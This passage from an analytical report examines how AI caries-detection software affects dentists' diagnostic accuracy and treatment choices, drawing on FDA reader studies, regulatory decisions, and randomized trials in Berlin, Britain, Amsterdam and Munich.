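The extra lesions detected outnumber the extra false positives only when the share of decayed surfaces exceeds a threshold, which differs between Overjet's clearances. The next table includes a version the FDA cleared in March 2024 for children aged 4 to 11. Innolitics' *Overjet Caries Assist-Pediatric* reports the reader study for that version, with 20 dentists and 636 images.

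| Clearance and images | Rise in dentists' sensitivity (points) | Fall in specificity (points) | Share of surfaces decayed at which extra lesions equal extra false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, bitewings | 18.3 | 0.9 | 4.7% |
| 2023, bitewings | 13.9 | 0.4 | 2.8% |
| 2023, periapicals | 13.4 | 0.4 | 2.9% |
| 2024, children | 11.8 | 1.1 | 8.5% |

For the 2023 version, 2.8% corresponds to about 2.4 decayed surfaces among the 86. The software may still do more good than harm below that level, because missing a deep lesion may be much worse than marking a sound surface.

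These rough calculations assume that Overjet counted the dentists' results by tooth surface, as it did for the software alone, and that the average results apply to every patient. The drop in specificity is small, and the confidence intervals overlap (98.5–99.4% without the software and 98.0–99.0% with it). Neighbouring bitewings often show some of the same surfaces, so a patient has fewer than 86 separate ones. False positives probably also cluster in blurred images and crowded mouths, so many patients would have none and a few would have several. A dentist may reject some false positives on the X-ray after examining the tooth.

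### How many false marks the dentists accepted

In the 2022 tests, Overjet tested the software alone and ran the reader study on 352 images each, apparently the same ones, so the dentists' review can be examined more closely. According to Innolitics, the images showed 7,129 surfaces, 243 of them decayed. The software marked 175 of the decayed surfaces and 131 of the 6,886 sound ones. Its specificity was therefore 98.1%, but only 57% of its marks were correct.

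Thirteen dentists read the images. Their specificity was 99.3% without the software and 98.4% with it, or about 48 and 110 false positives per dentist. With the software, the average dentist found about 44 more real lesions and marked about 62 more false positives.

If seeing the marks did not cause the dentists to make new mistakes of their own, they accepted at least 62 of those 110 false positives from the software. They would then have accepted between 47% and 84% of its 131 false marks. The estimate is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the specificity with software ran from 94.5% to 98.8%. Still, the dentists appear to have accepted about half of the false marks or more, even though they had no fillings to sell.

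In the 2023 tests, the software's false positive rate on bitewings was 0.9%, down from 1.9%, and the false positive rate of dentists who used it rose by 0.4 points instead of 0.9. In both years, the dentists' increase was a little under half of the software's own rate. On periapical images, it was about two thirds (0.4 points against 0.6%). The 2023 comparison is weaker because the software and the dentists read different numbers of images. Still, the simplest explanation for the smaller increase is that the software made fewer false marks, not that dentists got better at rejecting them.

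### Results for two competing products

VideaHealth, another Boston company, obtained clearance for its decay detector in April 2022 (K213795). It reported a positive predictive value, the share of marks that are correct, of 59.5%, according to Innolitics' *Videa Caries Assist*. That is close to the 57% in Overjet's 2022 test. A buyer who compared it with Overjet's headline specificity of 98% or 99% would be misled, because the two companies chose different measures. If 3.4% of surfaces were decayed, as in Overjet's 2022 test, about 75% of the marks from Overjet's 2023 version would be correct. VideaHealth's test images also showed more disease than images from typical check-ups would, with at least one lesion on 61% of the test images.

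VideaHealth tested 21 dentists on 226 bitewings. All 21 had a better combined score with the software, and their sensitivity rose significantly. They made at least one false mark on 29% of decay-free images without the software and 33% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average number of false marks per image fell.

Pearl's Second Opinion, cleared in March 2022 as K210365, differs in that the dentist finishes reading the X-ray before seeing the software's marks. Pearl had 25 readers look for decay and three other problems in 2,010 images, half of them with the software's help. Their combined score for decay rose only from 0.740 to 0.758, though the increase was statistically significant. Seventeen of the 25 detected decay with higher sensitivity, and Innolitics lists 23 as improving their false positive rate for it.

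Pearl's results are the best evidence in these files that dentists can use software to find more decay without raising more false alarms. Reading the X-ray first may help because dentists form an opinion before they see the software's marks. But this can't fully explain the results, since VideaHealth's dentists saw the software's marks from the start and also made fewer false marks on average. The products, images and experts also differed, so the effect of reading order can't be isolated by comparing the tests.

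### What the companies did not have to measure

In these reader studies, the dentists marked X-rays but did not choose treatments, so the results do not show whether they would treat an additional enamel lesion with fluoride or a filling. Researchers in a Berlin trial did ask dentists about treatment. The readers also had no patient to examine, although the intended use of Overjet's program depends on the dentist combining its marks with an examination.

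No one followed the patients. Follow-up could have shown how much of the extra detection was overdiagnosis, and whether earlier detection prevented root canals or lost teeth. Overjet's summary doesn't contain even an indirect measure of these outcomes, such as the number of fillings placed.

The readers also had no financial stake in what they found. Companies may have paid them for their time, but they couldn't sell fillings for the teeth they examined. In the treatment rule based on Chalkley and Listl's model, this sets the weight of the fee, *f*, to zero. A reader study can therefore measure automation bias, but it can't show what happens when accepting a doubtful mark also fills an empty appointment. The 14 dentists who read bitewings for Overjet made about 40% more false positives with the software than without it. If the Zurich and Scottish findings on fees apply to the review of AI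 marks, the increase would be larger in a practice that earns money from each filling.

### Why the FDA moved this software to a lower risk class

Until 2020, the FDA placed decay detectors in class III, its highest risk class, which requires a demanding premarket approval application. In *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018), the agency proposed moving them to class II, along with programs that mark suspected breast cancer and lung nodules. In class II, a company can use the cheaper 510(k) route if it also meets special controls, which are rules specific to that type of device.

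The FDA recognized that false positives might lead to unnecessary imaging or invasive procedures, and that false negatives might delay care. It argued that companies could reduce both risks by showing, for example in reader studies, that clinicians perform better with the software. Labels that state the software's expected performance and the situations in which it may fail would reduce the risks further.

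Overjet's studies show a weakness in this argument. A combined score can improve because readers find many more lesions, even if they also make more false positives. In both 2022 and 2023, Overjet's software reduced the risk of missed decay but increased the risk of false alarms, and the company called this a clear benefit. That may be right, but it depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the reader studies did not measure.

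The FDA made the change final in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). One of the two commenters had asked it to require data from clinical use when necessary, periodic retraining of clinicians and a quality assurance process. The agency declined, noting that it had nearly 20 years of experience with such devices and had received no reports of problems with them in the past ten years. It added that it could still order a company to monitor a class II device after sale under certain conditions.

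A lack of reports is weak evidence that needless fillings are rare, though. Someone will probably notice if software crashes or mixes up two patients, but neither the patient nor the dentist is likely to report a filling that followed a false mark.

Later products can also be cleared without any test of dentists. Innolitics' *Second Opinion CC* reports that Pearl named Overjet's 2023 program as one of two predicates for a newer decay detector, and tested only whether the new software by itself was no worse than Pearl's earlier product. The FDA's 2018 proposal had allowed for such comparisons. They are cheaper than a reader study but provide no new information on whether dentists catch the software's errors.

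### The petition to skip some reviews

In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to loosen the rules further. The change would have let a company with one earlier clearance sell certain new products without a 510(k) review. The FDA (2025) listed the device types covered, which included the class of image analyzers that contains dental decay detectors. Overjet, VideaHealth and Pearl would all have met the requirement for an earlier clearance, as would a company whose only cleared product marked lung nodules, even if its next product was for teeth.

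Harrison.ai argued that the US process was burdensome and unsuited to a fast-changing technology. Companies therefore offered American clinicians fewer functions than they sold in Europe, as Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, an article for the trade site AuntMinnie. If an AI tool detects disease that clinicians miss, delaying it harms patients too. The company also proposed safeguards to replace the review, including user training and a plan to monitor each product after sale. The existing special controls would have stayed in force. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, its later response to the decision, Harrison.ai wrote that it had never aimed to reduce safeguards.

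The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption. It argued that success with one product does not guarantee success with the next, because performance depends on the training data, the patients and the type of image. It also warned that AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or delaying a diagnosis, and that systems for monitoring AI after sale were underdeveloped.

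The American College of Radiology took a more conditional position, suggesting changes in case the FDA granted the petition. In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), it asked for independent monitoring through a national registry and for public information to replace the 510(k) summaries, which exempted products would no longer have. Those summaries are the public's main source on how cleared devices perform. Without them, outsiders could not have calculated how many false marks Overjet's dentists accepted. The college also reported its members' concern that clinics would have to check the software themselves, unpaid.

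The college also suggested that the FDA might replace reader studies with tests of the software alone if only clinicians qualified to read images without help could use exempted devices. That would have removed useful evidence. The 13 dentists in Overjet's 2022 study were licensed to read X-rays without help, but their false positives more than doubled when they used the software, an increase that a test of the software alone would not have shown.

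The FDA had 180 days to respond before the law would treat the petition as granted, and it refused the petition in a letter dated April 1, 2026. Carey details its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one category of detection or diagnosis software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a clearance. This is strong evidence that one clearance does not prove a company can test its next product properly.

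The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a device less safe or effective. A clinician may not learn whether the software was right about an individual patient before it leads to a misdiagnosis. The FDA's example was a mark on a mammogram, which a doctor often can't confirm or dismiss without a biopsy. A dentist has a similar problem with a shadow between two back teeth, where drilling may be the only way to see the tissue.

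This reasoning supports testing before sale, but it weakens the FDA's earlier case for class II. If clinicians often can't recognize a false result, their review will not reliably correct it, and a lack of complaints does not show that such errors are rare. The agency did not propose new requirements for products it had already cleared. It suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA agrees in advance to specified updates and how the company will test them.

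### The case for clearing the software anyway

In Overjet's 2023 bitewing test, dentists working without the software missed about 35% of the decayed surfaces, including nearly a third of the dentin lesions. With the software, they missed about a fifth of the dentin lesions. For every 100 dentin lesions, they found 11 more that could be treated before they grew. Some of those 11 might otherwise have led to a root canal or an extraction, which does much more damage than a small unnecessary filling.

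Finding enamel lesions can also prevent drilling, if the dentist then uses the noninvasive treatments in the ADA's guideline. Under that guideline, a false positive that resembles an early lesion leads to varnish and another check, which is a small burden for the patient. The patient suffers lasting harm only if someone drills the tooth.

Refusing clearance would not have removed the incentive to overtreat, since dentists earned fees for fillings before they had AI. The FDA regulates the device and does not set those fees. If it had required a trial that measured patient outcomes, the results might have taken years, because early decay often grows slowly. Patients would have gone without the additional detection in the meantime.

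The FDA could still ask for better evidence after clearance. Practices already record the fillings they place and often keep the X-rays. A company could compare treatment before and after a practice adopts its software, and independent dentists could examine a sample of the X-rays without knowing which teeth were filled. If the legal conditions were met, the FDA could require such a study under its existing powers to order monitoring after sale, while the product stayed on the market.

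## The Berlin trial: dentists found more early decay and chose more drilling

The companies that sought US clearance tested how many lesions dentists marked, but not how the dentists would treat them. In 2021, Sarah Mertens and colleagues at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, published a randomized trial that examined both. Their results were the first direct evidence that AI marks can change treatment. With the software, dentists found more early decay and chose to drill more often, even though they earned nothing from the extra fillings.

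### How the dentists read the X-rays

The 22 dentists worked at the Charité or in private practices in Berlin. All had more than two years of clinical experience, and none had used the software, dentalXrai Pro, before the trial. *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists’ gaze during caries detection* (Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and reports where the dentists looked while they read the X-rays.

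Each dentist read 20 bitewings drawn at random from a pool of 140, ten with the software and ten without. Before each one, the dentist drew a slip of paper from an envelope to learn whether to use the software. Because every dentist worked both ways, a few who were unusually keen on drilling could not distort the comparison much.

The dentists always looked at the plain X-ray first. When the slip allowed it, they could then turn on the software's overlay, which showed decay in red and existing fillings in blue. They generally waited until the second half of their viewing time. They told an assistant which surfaces between the teeth were decayed and how they would treat each lesion. The options were no treatment, noninvasive treatment such as fluoride varnish, microinvasive treatment such as resin infiltration, or invasive treatment such as a filling.

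Five experts set the reference standard by looking at the same X-rays, and two reviewers agreed on the depth of each lesion. Nobody examined the teeth under a microscope, so the experts may have been wrong about some of the faintest lesions.

### More early decay found and more fillings chosen

The dentists' sensitivity rose from 72% to 81% with the software, according to a doctoral thesis by Arsiwala-Scheppach (2024), who co-authored the trial. The area under the curve, which combines sensitivity and specificity (1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing), rose from 0.85 to 0.89. Both increases were statistically significant.

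The gain in sensitivity came from enamel lesions. The trial showed no such gain for early dentin lesions, which are confined to the outer third of the dentin, or for deeper ones. Mertens and colleagues concluded that the software helps dentists spot minute changes, but that dentists need no help with obvious ones. They also wrote, in a passage quoted by Dental Tribune, that the software "did not greatly alter specificity", so the extra detections did not come with many more false positives.

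DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries* reports the treatment choices. For enamel lesions, the software raised invasive treatment from 17% of decisions to 24% and noninvasive treatment from 32% to 36%, so it increased drilling more than preventive care. For early dentin lesions, invasive treatment rose from 55% to 66%. Both increases in invasive treatment were statistically significant.

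Filling an enamel lesion goes against most professional advice, including the ADA's. Whether to fill an early dentin lesion is less clear. Three Dutch radiologists chose treatments for the X-rays in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, and they would have filled 2 of 96 enamel lesions and 35 of 52 (67%) lesions in the outer dentin. By that standard, the Berlin dentists chose to drill far too many enamel lesions even without AI, and still more with it. But for early dentin lesions, the software brought their filling rate almost exactly to the radiologists' rate. This comparison is rough, because the X-rays were different and experts elsewhere might choose fewer fillings.

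Falk Schwendicke, who led the trial, also co-founded dentalXrai, the company that sold the software. In an article on AI and caries diagnosis, he and Krois, a co-author on the trial, mention that the company and its sales partners advertised with a slogan about never overlooking caries again. According to the German science news service idw, a large technology company has since bought dental AI software that Schwendicke's team developed. In the gaze paper, Schwendicke declared that he co-founded the company, and the researchers stated that it had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

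A founder stands to gain from a finding that his software makes dentists more accurate, so it is especially important that outsiders confirm that result. The increase in drilling is more credible because it is awkward for a company that promises better care. Some dentists might see the increase as a reason to buy the software, but Mertens and colleagues presented it as a risk of overtreatment.

### Overtreatment without a false positive

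Suppose 100 enamel lesions are all real, and fluoride and monitoring would be enough for every one. Each lesion that a dentist drills is then overtreated, even though the diagnosis is correct. The number drilled depends on how many lesions the dentist finds and what share of those the dentist drills. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Lesions found | Share of found lesions drilled | Lesions drilled |
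|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| With software, same treatment habits | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| With software, more willing to drill | 80 | 30% | 24 |

The software raises sensitivity from 60% to 80% and leaves specificity at 100%, meaning none of these dentists makes a false positive, so it would look clearly successful in a reader study. But the number of needless fillings rises by a third if the dentist's habits stay the same, and doubles if the dentist also becomes more willing to drill.

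Better detection could account for much of the Berlin result for enamel lesions. If the researchers counted missed lesions as untreated, finding more lesions would raise the share drilled even if dentists treated the ones they found no differently. This explanation works less well for early dentin lesions, because the software did not significantly improve their detection, yet invasive treatment rose by 11 percentage points. The software's marks probably led some dentists to fill lesions they would have found without it.

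A mark could have this effect by removing a doubt that was holding the dentist back. A dentist who sees a faint shadow may decide to wait partly because it might not be decay. A red outline suggests that it is, so a dentist who fills whatever is definitely decayed will then drill. But the outline doesn't show whether the lesion is growing or whether the surface has a hole, which are better reasons to fill a tooth.

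The dentists' eye movements also suggest that the marks changed how they examined the X-rays. Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues had usable recordings for 349 of the readings. With the software, dentists' eyes settled a median of 25 times on teeth with no decay or fillings, compared with 32 without it. For teeth with decay in the middle third of the dentin, the median was 17 with the software and 43 without it. Dentists also searched a little less systematically with the software, making fewer moves from one tooth to its neighbour.

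The researchers interpret this as efficiency, with the software sparing dentists effort on easy parts of the image. It could equally mean that dentists checked less because they trusted the marks, and the researchers call for further work on over-trust. Four of the 27 such comparisons between the groups reached statistical significance, and one or two would probably have done so by chance.

### Choices without a fee or a patient

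The dentists in Berlin were judging archived X-rays of people they would not treat, so they earned no more by choosing a filling than by choosing fluoride. The trial shows that AI can lead dentists to choose more drilling even when they don't profit from it, although those from private practices may have brought habits formed while earning fees.

The trial can't show how large the increase would be in a practice that earns money from each filling. In the earlier example of the treatment rule, the fee lowered a dentist's threshold for filling a tooth from 37.5% to 18.75%. If a mark from the software raised the estimated chance of needing a filling from 10% to 30%, a dentist who weighs the fee would therefore fill the tooth, but one who ignores it would not. But a dentist who already fills 90% of early dentin lesions without AI has few left to add. The fee could therefore make the software's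 effect larger or smaller, depending on how much the dentist drilled before.

The trial also lacked some of the things that usually limit drilling. The dentists could not dry a tooth and look at it, compare the image with an older one, or ask how often the patient came for check-ups. No patient could object to the injection or the cost. In a real practice, this information and these objections might lead a dentist to drop some of the extra fillings, but a frightened patient or a history of rapid decay could also lead a dentist to add some. The participants were younger than the average German dentist, and all the X-rays came from one hospital.

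### What early detection does over a lifetime

Before the trial, Schwendicke, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Proximal Caries Detection*, had estimated how AI detection would affect a tooth over a lifetime. They used a Markov model, which simulates a tooth moving each year between states such as sound, decayed, filled and extracted, with a set probability for each move. They simulated back teeth from age 12 and calculated how long each tooth lasted and what its care cost under German fees.

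In the researchers' main scenario, dentists used resin infiltration to stop early lesions and filled only those that had reached the middle of the dentin or beyond. For lesions in the inner enamel, the researchers assumed that AI raised sensitivity from 24% to 68% and lowered specificity from 97% to 86%. The figures for AI were the accuracy of the software alone, so the simulated dentists in effect accepted every mark it made.

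A false positive in this scenario led to needless infiltration, which cost money but did not start a series of fillings. Fillings have longer-term consequences because they can fail. In the model, 1.6% failed each year, and a quarter of those failures led to a root canal and a tenth to an extraction. When the researchers assumed instead that dentists filled every lesion they detected, AI went from an advantage to a serious disadvantage.

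In *Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection*, Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues (2022) later put the Berlin dentists' actual accuracy and treatment choices into such a model. They counted 23 dentists instead of 22. The teeth in their analysis last fewer years because they followed them from age 31.

| Analysis | Treatment of early lesions | Years a tooth lasts, with AI / without | Cost per tooth, with AI / without |
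|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, patients at low risk | Resin infiltration | 64 / 62 | €298 / €322 |
| 2020, patients at high risk | Resin infiltration | 61 / 58 | €402 / €482 |
| 2020, patients at low risk | Filling | 56 / 62 | €468 / €321 |
| 2022 | As chosen by the Berlin dentists | 49 / 49 | €330 / €330 |

In the 2020 model, the choice between infiltration and filling affects the results far more with AI, because dentists using it find many early lesions. Unaided dentists find few, so their results barely change with the treatment. In 2022, the extra drilling cancelled the benefit of better detection. AI was the more cost-effective option in 41% of the simulations and reading without AI in 43%.

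The 2020 results also give a rough idea of how much drilling cancels the benefit of AI. If the effects grow in proportion to the share of early lesions that dentists fill, AI stops saving money when they fill about 14% and stops preserving teeth at about 25%. The Berlin dentists with AI chose invasive treatment for 24% of enamel lesions and 66% of early dentin lesions, so the 2020 model would predict that AI did harm. The 2022 analysis instead found a tie. A likely reason is that the Berlin dentists were already good at finding decay, so the software changed fewer of their decisions. Their sensitivity was 72% without AI, while seven dentists in the study behind the 2020 model averaged 36%.

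These are simulations, and no one has followed real patients for decades. The 2020 scenario in which dentists fill everything probably includes fillings in sound teeth that the software wrongly marked, so it may exaggerate the harm of drilling real lesions. *Economic evaluation of AI-based oral disease screening* (Sahoo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found only four economic studies of AI in detecting oral disease. All four used German dental care, and Schwendicke was first author of three. AI did better in the three based on modelled treatment, but not in the one based on choices dentists made in a trial.

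### ADEPT: more enamel lesions and more false positives

*The ADEPT study* (Devlin, Williams and colleagues, 2021), published in Britain in the same month as the Berlin trial, tested AssistDent, a program built specifically to find enamel lesions. The researchers randomly assigned 12 dentists to read 24 bitewings with the program and 11 to read them without it. Sensitivity for enamel lesions was 75.8% with the program and 44.3% without it. Specificity was 85.4% with the program and 96.3% without it.

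The X-rays showed 65 enamel lesions and 241 sound surfaces, which gives the following averages per dentist. The last row is calculated as if each dentist drilled 17% of the surfaces they marked, the share of enamel lesions that the Berlin dentists would have drilled without AI.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Enamel lesions correctly marked | 29 | 49 |
| Sound surfaces wrongly marked | 9 | 35 |
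| Share of marks that were correct | 76% | 58% |
| Surfaces drilled, if the dentist drills 17% of marks | 6 | 14 |

The program added about 20 correct marks per dentist and 26 false ones. Even if the dentists' habits stayed the same, drilling would more than double, and about 6 of the 14 drilled surfaces would be sound. These fillings are hypothetical because Devlin and colleagues did not ask for treatment decisions.

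False positives rose much more in ADEPT than in Berlin, perhaps because the ADEPT dentists saw the program's arrows from the start and had to delete the wrong ones, whereas the Berlin dentists read the plain X-ray first. The studies also defined disease differently. Devlin and colleagues counted an enamel lesion as real if any one of their experts had marked it, so some of the 65 lesions may have looked sound to the other experts.

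Three of the four authors worked for Manchester Imaging, the company that makes AssistDent, two as directors and one as software manager. They acknowledged the false positives but considered the risk to patients minimal as long as dentists follow the guidelines and leave enamel lesions unfilled. But the Berlin dentists chose invasive treatment for 17% of enamel lesions before the software had marked anything. Devlin and colleagues also cite a study that did not involve AI, in which training dentists to use a visual scoring system for caries significantly increased recommendations for overtreatment.

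### What researchers have tested since

Many later studies have also measured detection but not treatment. In *AI-Assisted Panoramic Radiography Enhances Caries Detection by Dentists*, 15 dentists read 402 wide X-rays of the whole mouth, and the listed outcomes included accuracy and reading time but not treatment. In *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software*, interns and specialists' sensitivity for decay rose from 82% to 99% with AI, and their specificity rose from 82% to 97%. AI therefore does not necessarily increase false positives, at least among readers who make many of them unaided.

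The same paper argues that specificity matters more than sensitivity for caries because the treatment is irreversible, which is true of fillings but not of fluoride. The Berlin results also show that good specificity isn't enough, since drilling increased without a large change in specificity.

Few trials have recorded treatment choices. Researchers in Amsterdam did so with a later version of the Berlin software, and Pul, Tichy and colleagues did so for disease at the tips of the roots in *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies*. These trials suggest that AI can also make dentists more cautious. A separate Dutch crossover trial (NCT07027189) includes treatment decisions as a planned outcome, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

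### Early detection as a way to avoid drilling

Supporters of early detection can fairly reply that dentists can't stop a lesion they haven't found. Devlin and colleagues add that the number of early lesions helps a dentist judge a patient's future risk. If a patient suddenly develops many, the dentist can look for a medical or social cause and see them more often. Without AI, the dentists in their study missed more than half of the enamel lesions.

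The case report *AI-Augmented Digital Diagnostics in Minimally Invasive Dentistry* describes an example of such care. The dentist put concentrated fluoride varnish on one of the patient's molars, taught the patient to clean between the teeth, and planned another check after six months. There were no results yet from that check, and one case can't show how often dentists make this choice.

Mertens and colleagues accepted the case for early detection, but proposed that companies add treatment advice for each lesion based on its depth. Dentists might then, they wrote, use the extra sensitivity to provide "better, not necessarily more invasive care." Schwendicke and colleagues had already suggested this in 2020, after modeling what happens when dentists fill every lesion. For example, a program could label a mark as an enamel lesion and list fluoride, infiltration and monitoring as the options.

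Such advice would address the cause of the extra drilling more directly than raising the threshold for marking lesions, which would hide some that fluoride could stop. It would help most with dentists who drill out of habit or because they treat every mark as a cavity. But the program would have to judge depth correctly, and depth alone does not determine whether a lesion is active, whether the surface has a hole or whether the patient will return. Dentists may not want the advice, since more than four in five in the ADA survey had no plans to use AI for treatment recommendations.

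A dentist who already knows that an enamel lesion needs no filling but wants the fee would learn nothing from the advice. The advice might still have some effect if patients could see it, because a dentist who proposed a filling when the advice on the screen was fluoride would have to explain the difference.

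## The Amsterdam and Munich trials: cautious software made dentists more cautious

In two later studies of newer versions of the Berlin software, dentists reported less disease with the software than they did without it. The Amsterdam study looked at early decay between the teeth, as the Berlin study had, while a trial coordinated from Munich looked at damage at the tips of the roots. The most likely reason these results differ from Berlin's is that the newer software marked disease less readily, although the studies also differed in other ways.

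### Early decay in Amsterdam

*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, published in September 2026, describes how six final-year dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists judged the same 369 tooth surfaces on X-rays twice. They first worked unaided, then at least four weeks later with marks from version 3.0.12 of dentalXrai Pro (the Berlin dentists had used version 1.0.4). For each surface, they recorded how deep any decay went and how sure they were. As the reference standard, three other radiologists had agreed that 217 surfaces were sound and 152 were decayed.

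The software was very cautious. It left 99% of the sound surfaces unmarked but found only 55% of the decayed ones, fewer than any of the three groups found unaided.

| | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with software | Specificity without software | Specificity with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 59% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| General dentists | 72% | 64% | 92% | 97% |
| Radiologists | 78% | 70% | 91% | 94% |

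With the software, the average general dentist found about 12 fewer lesions and made about 11 fewer false positives. Only the students improved significantly in the main statistical test, which scored how close each judgement came to the reference depth.

Whether this trade-off is good for patients depends on which lesions the dentists no longer found. The three reference radiologists had also agreed on a treatment for every surface.

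| Depth of decay | Surfaces | No action | Monitoring | Filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 217 | 0 | 0 |
| Enamel | 96 | 7 (7%) | 87 (91%) | 2 (2%) |
| Outer dentin | 52 | 0 | 17 (33%) | 35 (67%) |
| Deeper dentin | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The software was weakest on subtle early lesions, so many of the 12 missed lesions were probably in the enamel. If all of them were, a dentist who found them and followed the reference radiologists would have monitored about 11 and filled almost none. When a dentist misses a lesion that would only have been monitored, the patient loses a follow-up check, which matters only if the lesion grows. A dentist who drilled 17% of enamel lesions, as the Berlin dentists chose to do without AI, would have filled two of the 12, and those two patients might have been better off if their lesions were missed.

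The researchers also collected the readers' treatment choices, but put the results in an online supplement. In the main paper, they argue that higher specificity would make patients less likely to get unnecessary fillings. This is reasonable for sound surfaces, but specificity doesn't measure how dentists treat real enamel lesions, which the Berlin dentists drilled more often with AI.

The study had only six readers in each group. The researchers estimated that the test had a 94% chance of detecting an effect among students, 70% among radiologists and 40% among general dentists. The lack of a significant change in the general dentists' accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the software didn't affect it.

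The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. Everyone used the software in the second session, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of repeating the task. The readers finished the second session 12.3 minutes sooner on average. The software's marks may have saved them time, or the readers may have hurried through a familiar task and overlooked faint shadows. Hurrying alone could have reduced both correct and false findings.

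Readers in all three groups also became more confident with the software, even when they were wrong. Without it, they were surer of their correct answers than of their mistakes. The software narrowed this gap more among students and general dentists than among radiologists. Doubt prompts a dentist to take a second X-ray or look at the tooth again, so a dentist who is as sure of wrong answers as of right ones will do this less often when it is needed.

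The researchers declared no conflicts of interest and no outside funding, which sets their study apart from much of the other evidence on this product.

### Lesions at the root tips in Munich

A dark area around the tip of a root can indicate inflammation that calls for root canal treatment. In the 2025 trial by Pul and colleagues, 30 dentists from Germany and Turkey looked for such areas on 50 panoramic X-rays, which show the whole mouth in one wide image. They read the images in blocks of five, and a slip from an envelope determined whether they used dentalXrai Pro, version 3.0.9, for each block. This random order avoids the main weakness of the Amsterdam design.

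The reference standard was also better than usual. Every patient had received a three-dimensional scan within a week of the panoramic X-ray, and two experts used the scans to decide which teeth were diseased. They found lesions at 106 of 1,251 teeth.

The dentists made 746 false positives without the software and 345 with it, in nearly equal numbers of readings. The false positive rate fell from 4.3% to 2.0%. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 46.0% without the software and 45.8% with it. It was low in both cases, probably in part because some lesions visible on the scans don't show up on a panoramic X-ray. About half of the lesions dentists reported without the software were real, compared with more than two thirds of those they reported with it.

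For treatment, the dentists could choose to wait, order further tests such as a scan, or start invasive treatment such as a root canal. They chose invasive treatment in 26.8% of cases with the software and 29.0% without it, and chose to wait in 23.0% with it and 20.7% without it. Pul and colleagues describe this as a shift toward more conservative treatment. The difference was not statistically significant in their two main tests (p = 0.265 and p = 0.062), but was borderline in another analysis.

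The number of invasive treatments may have fallen more than these percentages suggest. The percentages can hardly refer to all teeth, since more than 90% had no lesion. If they refer to teeth where a dentist reported a lesion, the number of those teeth fell from 1,450 to 1,095, and invasive treatments would have fallen by 30%, from about 420 to about 293. Most of that drop would come from dentists reporting fewer lesions, and only a little from gentler treatment of the lesions they still reported.

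Schwendicke, the company's co-founder, was also the senior researcher on this trial. Its main result helps the company, unlike the finding of extra drilling in Berlin, although according to the paper the work was independent of his affiliation with the company.

The software's effect varied with the dentists' experience. Those with up to ten years of experience found more of the lesions with the software (49% instead of 44%) and made less than half as many false positives. Those with more than 15 years also made fewer false positives, but they found fewer of the lesions (41% instead of 51%). Only seven dentists were in that more experienced group.

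### Whether dentists adopt the software's operating point

The Amsterdam researchers explain their results by anchoring, in which a first suggestion shapes later judgement. If they are right, readers move toward the software's operating point, its balance between missed disease and false alarms. The general dentists in their trial closed almost half of the gap between their own sensitivity and the software's, and about 70% of the gap in specificity. If this happens generally, whoever chooses the operating point influences how much disease dentists find.

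The general dentists also became more alike with the software. The confidence interval for their sensitivity ran from 59% to 83% without it and from 58% to 68% with it. Radiologists did not converge. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Education* reports a similar result from a study of dental instructors who used Pearl's Second Opinion. The software did not significantly improve the instructors' performance, but they agreed unanimously more often about sound surfaces and about early to moderate dentin lesions. Agreement among dentists who have all seen the same marks is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

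Anchoring should also make dentists find more when the software is more sensitive, and this does seem to happen. In Overjet's 2022 test, the dentists found many more lesions with the software, and their specificity fell almost to the software's level. *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Treatment Planning and Diagnostic Decision‐Making*, a systematic review, describes a study by Leemput and colleagues in which AI raised clinicians' sensitivity from 60.7% to 85.9% and lowered their specificity from 94.5% to 92.7%. In *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists*, however, AI significantly raised the dentists' sensitivity without reducing their specificity.

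Overjet's 2023 results fit the idea less well. The software's specificity on bitewings was about the same as that of dentists working without it, but the dentists' specificity fell slightly when they used it. They probably kept their own false positives and added some of the software's.

Software can change what a dentist reports in two ways. The dentist may accept a mark on a surface that had looked sound, or drop a finding because the software left the surface unmarked. Suppose a dentist finds 70 lesions and the software marks 55, including 50 that the dentist also found. A dentist who keeps every finding and accepts every correct mark reports 75 lesions, but one who reports only the lesions found by both reports 50. Cautious software can therefore increase or reduce the number of lesions found, depending on how dentists treat unmarked surfaces. In Overjet's tests, the dentists mostly added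 findings. In Amsterdam, if the software caused the change, the average general dentist dropped at least 12 correct findings.

The Munich trial is the hardest to explain as a simple move toward the software's sensitivity and specificity. An earlier evaluation on other images had put these at 65% and 87% for root-tip lesions. Dentists who moved toward those rates would have found more lesions and made more false positives, but the dentists in the trial did neither.

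The program may have been more cautious on the Munich images than in the earlier evaluation. This is hard to check because Pul and colleagues don't report how accurate the software alone was on these images. If its specificity really was 87%, it would have placed about 2,200 false marks across the readings with AI. The dentists reported only 345 false positives, so they would have rejected at least 84% of the false marks. That would be strong evidence that dentists can filter out false alarms, at least when a program makes so many that they learn to doubt it.

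### Other explanations for the contrast with Berlin

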